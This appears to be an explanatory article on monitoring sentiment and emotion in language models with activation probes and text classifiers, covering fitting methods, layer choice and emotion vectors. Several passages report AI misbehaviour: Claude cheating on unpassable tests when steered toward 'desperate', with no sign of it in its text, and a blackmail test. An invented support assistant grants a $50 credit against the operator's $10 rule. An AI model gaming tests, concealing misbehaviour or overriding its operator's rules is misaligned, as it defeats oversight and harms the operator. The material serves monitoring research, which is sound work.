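# Monitoring sentiment in language models: activation probes compared with text classifiers

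## What the two kinds of monitor read

Sentiment analysis automatically labels text by the attitude or feeling it expresses, in the simplest case as positive or negative. Companies use it on product reviews, social media posts and support messages. One way to do it is to give the words to a text classifier, a separate program that labels text. Many support conversations are now held by large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The operator of such a model can also monitor sentiment by recording the numbers the model computes while it processes the words, and running a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers.

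Probes are already used commercially to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such probes, and its findings informed their use in Google's Gemini models. Sentiment is a less settled case, partly because the word can mean several things in a conversation between a person and a model.

### From text to activations

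Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands of entries long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to the current vector and adds it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation, which some papers call a hidden state, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

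Layers also let the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the hidden state at a position depends only on the current token and those before it. So if a message opens with "Great", the activation on that word is the same whether praise or sarcasm follows. A probe that reads the activation at the end of the message has a better chance of detecting the sarcasm.

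A probe's reading also depends on which layer it uses. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are directions in activation space that each correspond to one emotion concept, such as "calm" or "desperate". In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the changed digit, so a probe there would have missed the danger. In later layers, the activations moved towards the "terrified" vector for the higher dose.

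### One conversation through both monitors

In an invented example, a shop's support assistant runs on a language model. The shop puts a rule at the top of every conversation, hidden from the customer, that forbids goodwill credits above $10. A customer writes, "Three weeks and still no refund. Great service." The model replies that it is very sorry, that the refund is on its way and that it has added a $50 credit.

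The text classifier reads the text the operator sends it, which may be the customer's message, the reply, or the whole exchange with the rule included, and returns a label or a score. A crude classifier that counts positive and negative words might label the customer's message as mixed because it contains "Great". A stronger one would probably label it as negative. The classifier is often itself a language model. Kramár and colleagues attach the text to a fixed prompt and take the classification from the model's answer. For a graded score, the operator can use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), the monitor is the open model Qwen3-14B, and the score is its probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

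The probe receives no words at all. While the model processes the conversation, monitoring code copies the activations at a chosen layer; Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. A linear probe has one learned weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A logistic function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the operator acts if that value exceeds a threshold. To cover a whole message, the probe also needs pooling, a way to combine many tokens into one score. The simplest way is to average w · x over all tokens.

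The list w defines a direction in activation space, and the product w · x measures how far the activation x points that way. When the direction separates positive from negative text, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) calls this quantity the "sentiment activation". In the refund example, the sentiment activation might be positive on "Great" and negative on the full stop after "service", by which point the model has processed the whole complaint. The example is invented, but Tigges and colleagues found that models collect sentiment at neutral tokens such as commas and full stops.

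Both monitors output a number that an operator can compare with a threshold, so researchers can test them on the same labelled conversations. The labels depend on what the monitor is for.

### Four things an operator may want to monitor

The simplest target is polarity, which is whether a text is positive or negative. Tigges and colleagues used it when they tested their directions on one-sentence film reviews with human labels. A shop might use it to count complaints each week, or to find out whether a new delivery firm has made customers unhappier. Polarity is a property of the text, so a text classifier is the natural tool.

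A second target is the user's emotion. Anger and grief are both negative, but a support team would handle them differently, and a message from someone in distress may need a human reply within minutes. Language models infer emotions from text, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, traces the emotion representations to specific regions of the models studied. The Tylenol case shows how a probe for the user's emotion could go wrong. The user writes cheerfully, but the "terrified" signal rises on the user's own words. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the signal as the model's assessment of the situation, so an operator who took it for the user's emotion would record fear that the user had not expressed.

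The third target is the emotion concept that shapes the model's reply. This is a claim about computation, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress that it does not imply subjective experience. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a sensible reply, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant" (the last token before the reply) and across the first 20 tokens of the reply. Values at the colon correlated with values in the reply at r = 0.87, against r = 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. Eight prompts is a small sample, but the result suggests that a probe can measure the second target or the third depending on which token it reads.

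An operator might monitor the emotion in a reply to keep the assistant's tone steady or to spot trouble early. Stanford's Luo Lab says in *how emotions affect llms* that the Anthropic experiments suggest "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models.

The fourth target is the unwanted behaviour that may follow from the emotion, such as the $50 credit in the refund example. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and steered it by adding a multiple of an emotion vector to its activations while it ran. Claude cheated on the tests about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector, and about 70% of the time when they strongly boosted it. In one boosted run that they examined, the text showed no clear sign of desperation.

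That is a reason to monitor emotion in order to catch behaviour, but the two are only loosely linked. In a separate test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both lowered the rate, so a score that runs only from negative to positive would be poor at detecting blackmail. An operator who cares mainly about one behaviour can also train a monitor on it directly, as Kramár and colleagues did for cyberattack requests. For the shop, a line of code that compares each credit with the $10 limit would work better than either kind of sentiment monitor.

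### Measures and criteria

Suppose the customer is angry in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and a monitor flags 16 of those 20 along with 49 of the other 980. Its accuracy, the share of conversations it labels correctly, is 94.7%. A monitor that never flags anything would be 98% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when the target is rare.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless or irrelevant cases that a monitor flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even at this rate, three out of four flags are false alarms. These false alarms lower F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 65) and recall (the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 16 out of 20). F1 is 0.38 here, on a scale from 0 to 1.

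Unlike all of these figures, AUROC does not change with the threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Masked by Consensus* because it does not depend on a threshold and remains reliable when one class is much rarer than the other. However, an operator cannot tell from a good AUROC how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

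Causal faithfulness is the degree to which a signal reflects something the model uses to produce its output. High accuracy does not establish it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own sentiment probes. Its tests measure what sentiment information can be recovered from the model Qwen, but not whether Qwen uses that information. To find out, researchers have to replace an activation with its value from another input (activation patching) or remove a direction from the activations (ablation), and then check whether the output changes.

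A comparison of probes and text classifiers therefore needs four criteria: accuracy, robustness to phrasing, causal faithfulness and cost. Accuracy here includes avoiding false alarms. Robustness matters because customers use negation, sarcasm and wording that the training data lacked. Causal faithfulness matters most for the third and fourth targets, where the operator wants to know what drives the model. A probe adds very little cost because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every conversation with a comparably capable language model could double the cost.

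### The information available to each monitor

In an ordinary run of a language model, the activations contain no information about the conversation that isn't in its text. The model's weights are fixed after training, so the preceding tokens determine every activation. Any evidence in the activations that the customer is angry therefore came from the text.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this formally. Let S be the text, R the activations that a model computes from it and T the label to predict. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because R is a function of S,

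I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Turning text into activations can lose information about a label but cannot add any. Pimentel and colleagues worked with grammatical labels and an older model, BERT, but this limit applies to any label, including how the model itself will behave. No information is lost if different texts always produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this is almost certain for the type of model behind current chatbots, given random starting weights and standard training, and reconstructed exact prompts from activations. Their proof does not cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory. Apart from such cases, a probe and a text classifier that receives the same text start from the same information.

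Activation probes and text classifiers do not start with equally usable information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines "usable information" relative to what the reader can compute, so processing can create it. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which in theory holds all the information in the decrypted version, though a reader with limited computing power can use only the decrypted version. A language model's processing may make information usable to a linear probe in a similar way. The probe cannot work out sarcasm from raw words, but it may be able to find it in an activation after many layers of computation. A strong text classifier can do that computation itself, starting from the text.

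A probe can have two advantages, the first of which is context. An activation in the reply draws on everything before it, including the customer's complaint and the hidden $10 rule. A classifier that receives only the reply has neither, so it may do worse than a probe simply because it received less text. A fairer comparison gives the classifier the same text. The experiments in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this on a task unrelated to sentiment, tracking whether files were locked while a model worked on them. Probes reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.79, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds a third monitor that combines text and activations, to test whether activations improve on predictions made from the visible history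 alone.

The other advantage is that the activations come from the model that is about to act. Another program can read the same words but does not have that model's weights. Ashuach and colleagues tested for this advantage by using either a model's own activations or another model's to predict whether the first model would answer a question correctly. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent benefit. When only one of the two models was right, they gave a benefit of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics.

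Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. The monitors used activations either from the original run or from the same model's run on a paraphrased or reformatted copy. Those using the original run did better on average in every setting, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best alternative. The gain was often larger where rewording the question changed how the model behaved. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent three tools for interpreting activations and had it predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did just as well with the transcript alone.

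None of these experiments measured sentiment, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that a probe's advantage over a capable text classifier given the same text will usually be small, and that a large reported gap is a reason to check what text the classifier received.

The one exception is when someone alters the activations directly. Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to a model's residual stream, choosing a plus or minus sign at random. The sign could not be inferred from the text, but monitors with access to the model's internal states learned to identify it. Steering with "desperate" is similar because the researchers added something to the activations that did not come from any earlier word. A probe might detect this addition before it affected any word of the reply, but nobody alters the activations in an ordinary support conversation.

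## Finding a sentiment direction in a model's activations

To find a sentiment direction, an operator collects positive and negative texts that are otherwise alike, runs the model on them and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. The operator then uses a fitting method to derive a single direction from the two groups. Any new text can be scored by projecting its activation onto that direction and comparing the result with a cut-off. Researchers first found such a signal in a network much simpler than today's language models, where it was a single number.

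### From one unit to a direction

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network without sentiment labels to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network represented the text so far as 4,096 numbers, called units, which it updated after every byte. The researchers then trained a logistic regression classifier on those units, with a penalty that pushed unhelpful weights towards zero, and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment. With a fitted threshold, this "sentiment neuron" alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Setting the unit to a fixed value also changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

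The network was trained only on product reviews, where sentiment is unusually useful for predicting the text that comes next. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues suggest this was because it had never learned about topics such as hospitality and location, which don't come up in product reviews.

Reading one unit is a special case of projecting onto a direction, where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A model doesn't have to store sentiment in a single unit. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions spread over many coordinates in GPT-2, a family of language models trained on general web text.

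According to the linear representation hypothesis, as described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space, so the same method should work for many concepts. Some of the evidence predates chatbots and comes from word vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the standard example, in which the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". The shared difference acts as a gender direction, and the same subtraction applied to positive and negative text gives a sentiment direction.

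Theory also gives a reason to expect such directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of language, that next-token prediction and gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights) together favour linear representations. The proof does not guarantee a direction for any particular concept in a real model. For example, some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which needs two dimensions.

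Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis covers several claims. It can mean that the activations for positive and negative versions of a text differ by a constant offset, that a linear probe can read the property from the activations, or that each activation is a sum of feature directions. An accurate sentiment probe is evidence for only the second claim.

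### Collecting matched texts

If the shop from the refund example took its positive texts from product reviews and its negative texts from refund requests, the fitted direction might separate reviews from refund requests, whatever their sentiment. Matched texts prevent this because they differ only in sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues used the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each prompt contains either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". They fitted their directions on 55 adjectives, 31 positive and 24 negative, and held back another 30 adjectives and all eight verbs for testing. They took the activations at the adjective's position in each layer, which the verb could not affect because it comes later in the sentence. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million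 to 2.8 billion parameters (learned numbers), all far smaller than current chatbots.

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) describes a problem caused by badly matched texts in a study of formality. The researchers identified features of formal writing from news articles and reader comments, then used those features to steer a model that was writing reviews. The model produced repetitive loops about the "president of the Senate" instead of formal reviews, because the features had picked up the vocabulary of the source texts along with their formality. The researchers solved the problem by comparing formal film reviews with informal ones. Similarly, the shop could take both groups of texts from its own support messages, with similar lengths and topics.

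A tight template also covers a very narrow range of language, so a direction fitted on film adjectives may work poorly on complaints that contain no emotional words.

### Five ways to fit the direction

Let P be the set of activations from positive texts and N the set from negative texts, all from the same layer. Tigges and colleagues compared five ways to find a direction d from P and N.

**Mean difference** subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one:

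d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean of P and μ₋ is the mean of N.

**K-means** ignores the labels. It sorts all the activations into two clusters by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its cluster. The direction runs from one final centre to the other:

d = c₁ − c₀

The operator needs labels only at the end, to decide which cluster is the positive one.

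**Principal component analysis (PCA)** also ignores the labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most. If μ is the mean of all the activations, d is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

Σ (u · (x − μ))²

**Logistic regression** trains a linear probe. It adjusts the weights w so that

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

is close to 1 for positive texts and close to 0 for negative ones. The direction is w divided by its own length, d = w / ‖w‖.

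**Distributed alignment search (DAS)** uses the model's output as well as its activations. It takes two prompts of opposite sentiment, with activations x and y. While the model processes the second prompt, DAS replaces only the part of y that lies along d, a vector of length 1:

y′ = y + ((x − y) · d) d

The model then continues from y′ and computes a logit for each possible next token, which is a raw score that it later converts into a probability. Training adjusts d to make the following difference as large as possible, summed over all prompts:

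logit(word that suits the first prompt) − logit(word that suits the second)

If the first prompt is positive, the two words might be "great" and "terrible". DAS looks for the direction with the strongest effect on the model's answer, which may not be the one that best separates the two groups. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit to its training prompts and push activations outside their usual range. They kept the simpler methods partly as a check on DAS.

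Mean difference and logistic regression both produce a list of numbers as long as the activation. The mean difference describes how activations shift between negative and positive text, while the logistic regression weights describe how to combine the numbers in an activation into a sentiment reading. Yao and colleagues show that the two lists respond differently to a change of coordinates, so they are distinct mathematical objects even when they look alike. In practice, logistic regression can learn weights that cancel out an unrelated source of variation, which mean difference cannot do.

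### A worked example

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the positive activations are (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the negative ones are (−1, 1) and (0, 2).

The positive mean is (2.5, 1.5) and the negative mean is (−0.5, 1.5). Subtracting gives d = (3, 0), or (1, 0) after dividing by its length. Projecting an activation onto (1, 0) simply returns its first number, so the positive texts score 3 and 2, and the negative ones −1 and 0. The two means score 2.5 and −0.5. A natural cut-off is the midpoint between them:

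(2.5 + (−0.5)) / 2 = 1.0

A new activation, (1.2, 5), scores 1.2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 1.2. This is just above the threshold of 1.0, so the monitor labels the text positive. The second number, 5, is far outside the training data's range of 1 to 2, but it doesn't affect the score. A projection therefore doesn't show whether an activation is unlike anything in the training set.

K-means and PCA find the same direction here because the largest difference among the four points happens to be in sentiment. If the second number in every activation were four times as large, both methods would give the vertical axis, where the positive and negative texts have identical values. Mean difference would still give (3, 0). Methods that don't use labels therefore depend heavily on matched texts, which differ mainly in sentiment.

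Including a constant b in a probe's score can also change the label. The logistic regression formula above has no constant, which fixes the cut-off at zero. With that restriction, the direction that separates the four points by the widest margin is (2, −1). The new activation then scores 2 × 1.2 − 5 = −2.6, and its label changes from positive to negative. With a constant included, the widest-margin direction is (1, 0) again and the cut-off is 1.0.

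The midpoint is only a starting value for the cut-off. An operator who wants few false alarms can score a sample of ordinary labelled conversations and move the cut-off until the false positive rate is acceptable.

### How similar the five directions are

Tigges and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare the directions fitted in the first layer of GPT2-small. They also tested whether each direction picked out positive and negative words in ordinary web text, using labels from GPT-4 as the correct answers.

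| Method | Uses sentiment labels to fit | Cosine similarity with mean difference | Accuracy on extreme tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Yes | 1.00 | 80% |
| K-means | No | 0.83 | 78% |
| PCA | No | 0.95 | 81% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.99 | 89% |
| DAS | Yes | 0.87 | 86% |

The lowest cosine similarity between the directions found by any two of the five methods was 0.73, for K-means and DAS. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of the five. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods all give noisy approximations of a single direction. That seems reasonable for mean difference, PCA and logistic regression, but less so for K-means and DAS, whose directions are about 43 degrees apart.

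Agreement between the five methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all learned from the same prompts. If the positive texts had shared some other property, all five directions could have picked it up. With 55 examples and 768 numbers per activation, logistic regression can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy means little except on held-back text. The K-means and PCA results are more persuasive in this respect, because those methods never use the labels and so cannot fit them.

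The accuracies in the table cover only tokens whose scores fell in the top or bottom 0.1%, or about one token in 500. GPT-4 labelled each one as positive, neutral or negative from a window of 20 tokens, and the researchers made only a cursory check of its labels. Logistic regression and mean difference find almost the same direction, but their accuracies differ by nine percentage points. A small difference in direction can change which tokens fall in the extreme 0.1%, and some of the gap may be chance.

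Most tokens between the extremes were neutral. An operator who scored individual tokens using a midpoint cut-off fitted on emotional adjectives would label every "the" and "of" as positive or negative. Two cut-offs, one near each end of the scale, would leave neutral words unlabeled.

One direction also seems to be enough to represent this kind of sentiment. When Tigges and colleagues let DAS use more dimensions, the fit improved on the training prompts but not on a different kind of prompt.

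### Choosing the layer

An operator can easily record every layer while collecting activations, then fit a direction at each one and choose between them. The choice should be based on text that does not closely resemble the training examples. In GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues found that K-means directions classified held-out film adjectives perfectly at every layer from 0 (the input to the first layer of computation) to 9, so that test gives no reason to prefer one of these layers to another.

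The layers did differ on a harder test, in which the researchers applied the same directions to adverbs in sentences about a traveller walking to a destination. Accuracy was 50% at layer 0, no better than guessing, then rose to 84% at layer 6 and fell to 32% at layer 12, the last one. In the larger GPT2-medium, it rose from 50% at layer 0 to 95% at layer 11 of 24, then dropped back to 50% by the end. These tests used a few dozen words at most, but layers near the middle also did best in patching experiments on real film reviews.

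Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) studied the question with much more data in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*. They trained probes at every layer of three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Three of their datasets contained film reviews labelled positive or negative, and a fourth contained texts labelled with one of six emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. Probes that read only the last token detected polarity best in the middle layers. The best layer was 8 of 16 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 13 of 28 in the 3-billion model, and between 11 and 14 of 32 in the 8-billion model.

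The peak is fairly flat, however. When the probes combined information from all the tokens, the best layer for polarity was sometimes as early as 3, 4 or 5. On SST-2, a set of one-sentence film reviews, the best probe for the largest model reached 96.05% at layer 3, and the runner-up reached 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of one sentence out of the 1,821 in the test set. Di Palma and colleagues also tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of combining tokens, and they report the combinations with the highest test accuracy, which favours those that scored well by chance. An operator can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of labelled texts and measuring accuracy on another.

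For emotions, by contrast, the best results for the two larger models came from layers 0 and 1, with accuracies of up to 87%. In the smallest model, a probe at layer 1 tied with one at layer 10. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that emotions are easier to find in early layers. Another explanation is that the texts often contain words that signal the emotion. In the earliest layers the model has hardly begun to combine words, so a probe there relies mostly on which words are present. That may be enough to tell joyful posts from angry ones, but it would fail on the Tylenol message, where only later layers reflected the dose. An early-layer probe would therefore be risky for emotions that depend on the situation.

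### Choosing which tokens to read

Many probing studies use only the last token, since its activation can include information from all the earlier tokens. This works less well when the sentiment comes early. Di Palma and colleagues give the example "I'm happy because my name is XYZ", in which the final word has nothing to do with happiness. Similarly, Radford and colleagues found in 2017 that their network did relatively worse on long documents, and they suspected it was focusing on the last few sentences.

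Di Palma and colleagues compared using the last token's activation with five ways of pooling activations across all tokens. Mean pooling averages each number in the activation, while max and min pooling keep its highest and lowest values. Another method joins the mean, max and min results into one list three times as long. The last takes a weighted average that favours tokens with larger average values. The joined list often worked best, with mean pooling and the weighted average close behind.

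How much pooling helped depended on the task. The best pooled probe scored at most one percentage point higher than the best last-token probe on the single sentences of SST-2, three to four points higher on the longer IMDB reviews, and 10 to 18 points higher on the emotion task. The shop's support messages often run to several sentences, so the shop would have good reason to try pooling.

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. With max pooling, the order can change the result. Suppose two tokens have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the probe's weights are (1, 1). Each token scores 2, so the maximum score is 2. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (2, 2), which scores 4, even though neither token had that activation. The operator should therefore pool in the same way when fitting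 the probe and when using it.

Pooling activations over a whole message is suitable for monitoring the message's polarity. The experiments on Claude suggested that activations at the colon before the reply are better for detecting the emotion concept that shapes the reply.

### Sentiment directions in diffusion language models

The models discussed so far generate one token at a time. Diffusion language models start from a sequence of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps, so the activation at any position can depend on words to its right as well as its left. Zhou and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect sentiment in the activations of four diffusion models. They masked half the tokens in 2,000 IMDB reviews, averaged the activations over each review and trained a logistic regression probe at every layer.

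| Model | Parameters | Accuracy at layer 0 | Highest accuracy | Layer with highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 80.9% | 84.7% | 8 (of 12) |
| SEDD | 124 million | 81.5% | 83.2% | 11 (of 12) |
| Dream | 7 billion | 88.5% | 98.2% | 17 (of 28) |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 86.4% | 98.1% | 23 (of 32) |

Sentiment is linearly readable in these models too, and more clearly in the larger ones. The figures may be too high because each review appeared three times with different tokens hidden, and the paper does not mention keeping all three copies together in either the training or the test data. If they were separated, a probe could have been trained on one copy of a review and tested on another.

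The best layers for reading sentiment are later in these diffusion models than in the Llama models, and in Dream and LLaDA accuracy stays within half a point of its peak through the last layer. The middle layers are a sensible first guess for an unfamiliar model, but that guess needs checking. The best layer for reading sentiment may also be a poor one for steering it. In MDLM, probes did best from layer 8 onwards, while steering had its largest effect at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, the later layers were better for both probing and steering.

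Monitoring a diffusion model also requires choosing when during generation to read its activations. Zhou and colleagues tracked features associated with sentiment in diffusion models as they generated text. At layer 7 of MDLM, the deepest of the three layers they tracked in that model, these features had completed half of their growth 23% of the way through generation. In Dream, all of the growth came in the final quarter, so a monitor that read its activations halfway through would probably miss the sentiment of the finished text.

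## Checking what the direction measures: polarity, emotion, tone and speaker

A direction that sorts film reviews correctly may also respond to other properties of a text, such as how formal it is, and it may miss distinctions the operator needs. Researchers can check for both problems by describing the same event in several versions that differ in one property at a time, then comparing the activations.

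In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 3,536 short texts. GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative version of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, in each of eight styles. Four styles are tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained), and four suit different readers (specialists, the general public, children and peers). In the formal complaint about the restaurant, the change causes "unnecessary delays for the patrons", while in the version for children, "people had to wait longer".

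### A stable direction that covers little of each difference

The researchers ran the texts through versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each matched pair, they subtracted the activation of the negative text from that of the positive one:

Δ = h(positive) − h(negative)

They averaged Δ over all the styles of 155 events and scaled the result to length 1 to get a shared sentiment direction d. They then averaged Δ over 33 new events, separately for the tone texts and the audience texts. These averages pointed almost the same way as d, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. But in a typical single pair, d accounted for only 17.2% to 30.1% of the squared length of Δ.

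A short calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose the Δ of every pair has a part of length 1 along d and a part of length 2 perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of Δ is 1² + 2² = 5, so d accounts for 1/5, or 0.2. Suppose also that the perpendicular part points in an unrelated direction in each pair. In the average of 100 pairs, the part along d still has length 1, but the perpendicular parts mostly cancel out, leaving a typical length of 2/√100 = 0.2. The cosine similarity between this average and d is

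1 / √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.98

Du and colleagues averaged 132 pairs each time (33 events in four styles), so the cosine similarity can be close to 1 even if the shared component is only a small part of the difference within each pair.

The direction d can still be a good monitor of polarity even though the share is small. In the example, every positive text scores exactly 1 higher than its negative partner, so d ranks all the pairs correctly. An operator needs that gap to be large compared with the spread of scores among unrelated messages. Neither the cosine nor the share measures this, so the operator still has to score individual labelled messages.

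### What the rest of the difference encodes

To study what d leaves out, Du and colleagues removed the part of each Δ that lies along it:

R = Δ − (Δ · d) d

To test whether the remainder R contains information about style or only chance differences in wording, the researchers averaged R for each style over the training events, then assigned each new pair to the style with the nearest average. They repeated the test many times with shuffled style labels. Accuracy with the real labels exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and 5 to 33 for audience.

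Both texts in a pair have the same tone, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes any fixed effect of tone. R still reflects tone's effect on the contrast between praise and complaint, which differs somewhat between formal and casual texts. The remainder also reflects the particular words of the two sentences, and the result does not show that tone makes up most of it.

The researchers also extracted a direction for each tone and added it to Llama's activations while the model wrote. In blind comparisons with control outputs, GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone 92.8% of the time, and 98.7% of the steered sentences kept the requested polarity. GPT-4o had also written the original texts, so the tone directions might have captured patterns specific to its writing. A small test on 40 sentences written by a person makes this less likely. The casual-to-formal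 direction ranked 18 of 20 matched pairs correctly, while random directions ranked about 10 correctly.

For the shop, the most useful check is to write the same complaints in several tones and compare their scores. If the restrained versions score close to the cut-off, the monitor will miss complaints from polite customers, and the training data should include more complaints like theirs.

### Building a vector for each emotion

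A polarity direction puts angry and grieving customers on the same side of the cut-off. To distinguish emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues built a separate vector for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. One topic was an employee finding out that a junior colleague earns more. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

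The researchers ran the model on the stories and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for an emotion e and subtracted the mean across emotions:

v = μₑ − μ

Here μₑ is the average for emotion e and μ is the average over all 171 emotions. Using the same 100 topics for every emotion helps cancel out the subject matter, much as matched pairs do for polarity.

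The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and applied PCA to the activations. They kept enough of the resulting directions, p₁, p₂ and so on, to explain half of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

v′ = v − Σ (v · pₖ) pₖ

This correction made the scores less noisy from token to token, although the uncorrected vectors led to the same broad findings. The benefit for a sentiment monitor is less certain, because *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* found that a similar correction in two small Qwen models improved emotion detection but did not consistently improve polarity detection.

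The same study tested how well a probe could classify tweets as positive or negative using only eight emotion scores per tweet, for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The probe was 88.66% accurate in the smaller model and 90.70% accurate in the larger one. Probes that used the whole activation were more accurate. An operator who already computes emotion scores can therefore get a fairly good polarity score from them, but a dedicated polarity probe is preferable if polarity is the only target.

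### Valence, arousal and what they leave out

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied PCA to the 171 emotion vectors themselves. The first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and ran from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones. For 45 of the emotions, they could compare these positions with human ratings of the emotion words from an earlier study. The first component correlated with ratings of valence (how pleasant the emotion is) at r = 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal (how intense it is) at r = 0.66.

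Together, the two components explain 41% of the variance, leaving most of the variation between emotion vectors unexplained. Outrage and nervousness are both unpleasant and intense, so a monitor that recorded only valence and arousal would have trouble telling them apart. The shop would need the individual vectors to send outraged customers to a manager and nervous ones to a patient adviser.

The correlations are also weak evidence of how well the vectors work on real messages. They show that the "joyful" vector is on the pleasant side of the map, but not that a message with a high "joyful" score is joyful. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the geometry as a sanity check and expect that much simpler models of text would produce a similar one.

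In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) tested this expectation on Google's Gemma 2 27B. The study built one set of emotion vectors from activations at layer 31 of 46 and another from the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. The embeddings alone gave a correlation with human valence of 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. For arousal, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.67. A good part of the valence structure therefore comes from vocabulary, even though the stories avoid naming the emotion, so a clear map of emotions does not prove that a probe takes context into account. Tests that change only a number, such as the Tylenol dose test, are better evidence that it does.

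### Whose emotion the vector tracks

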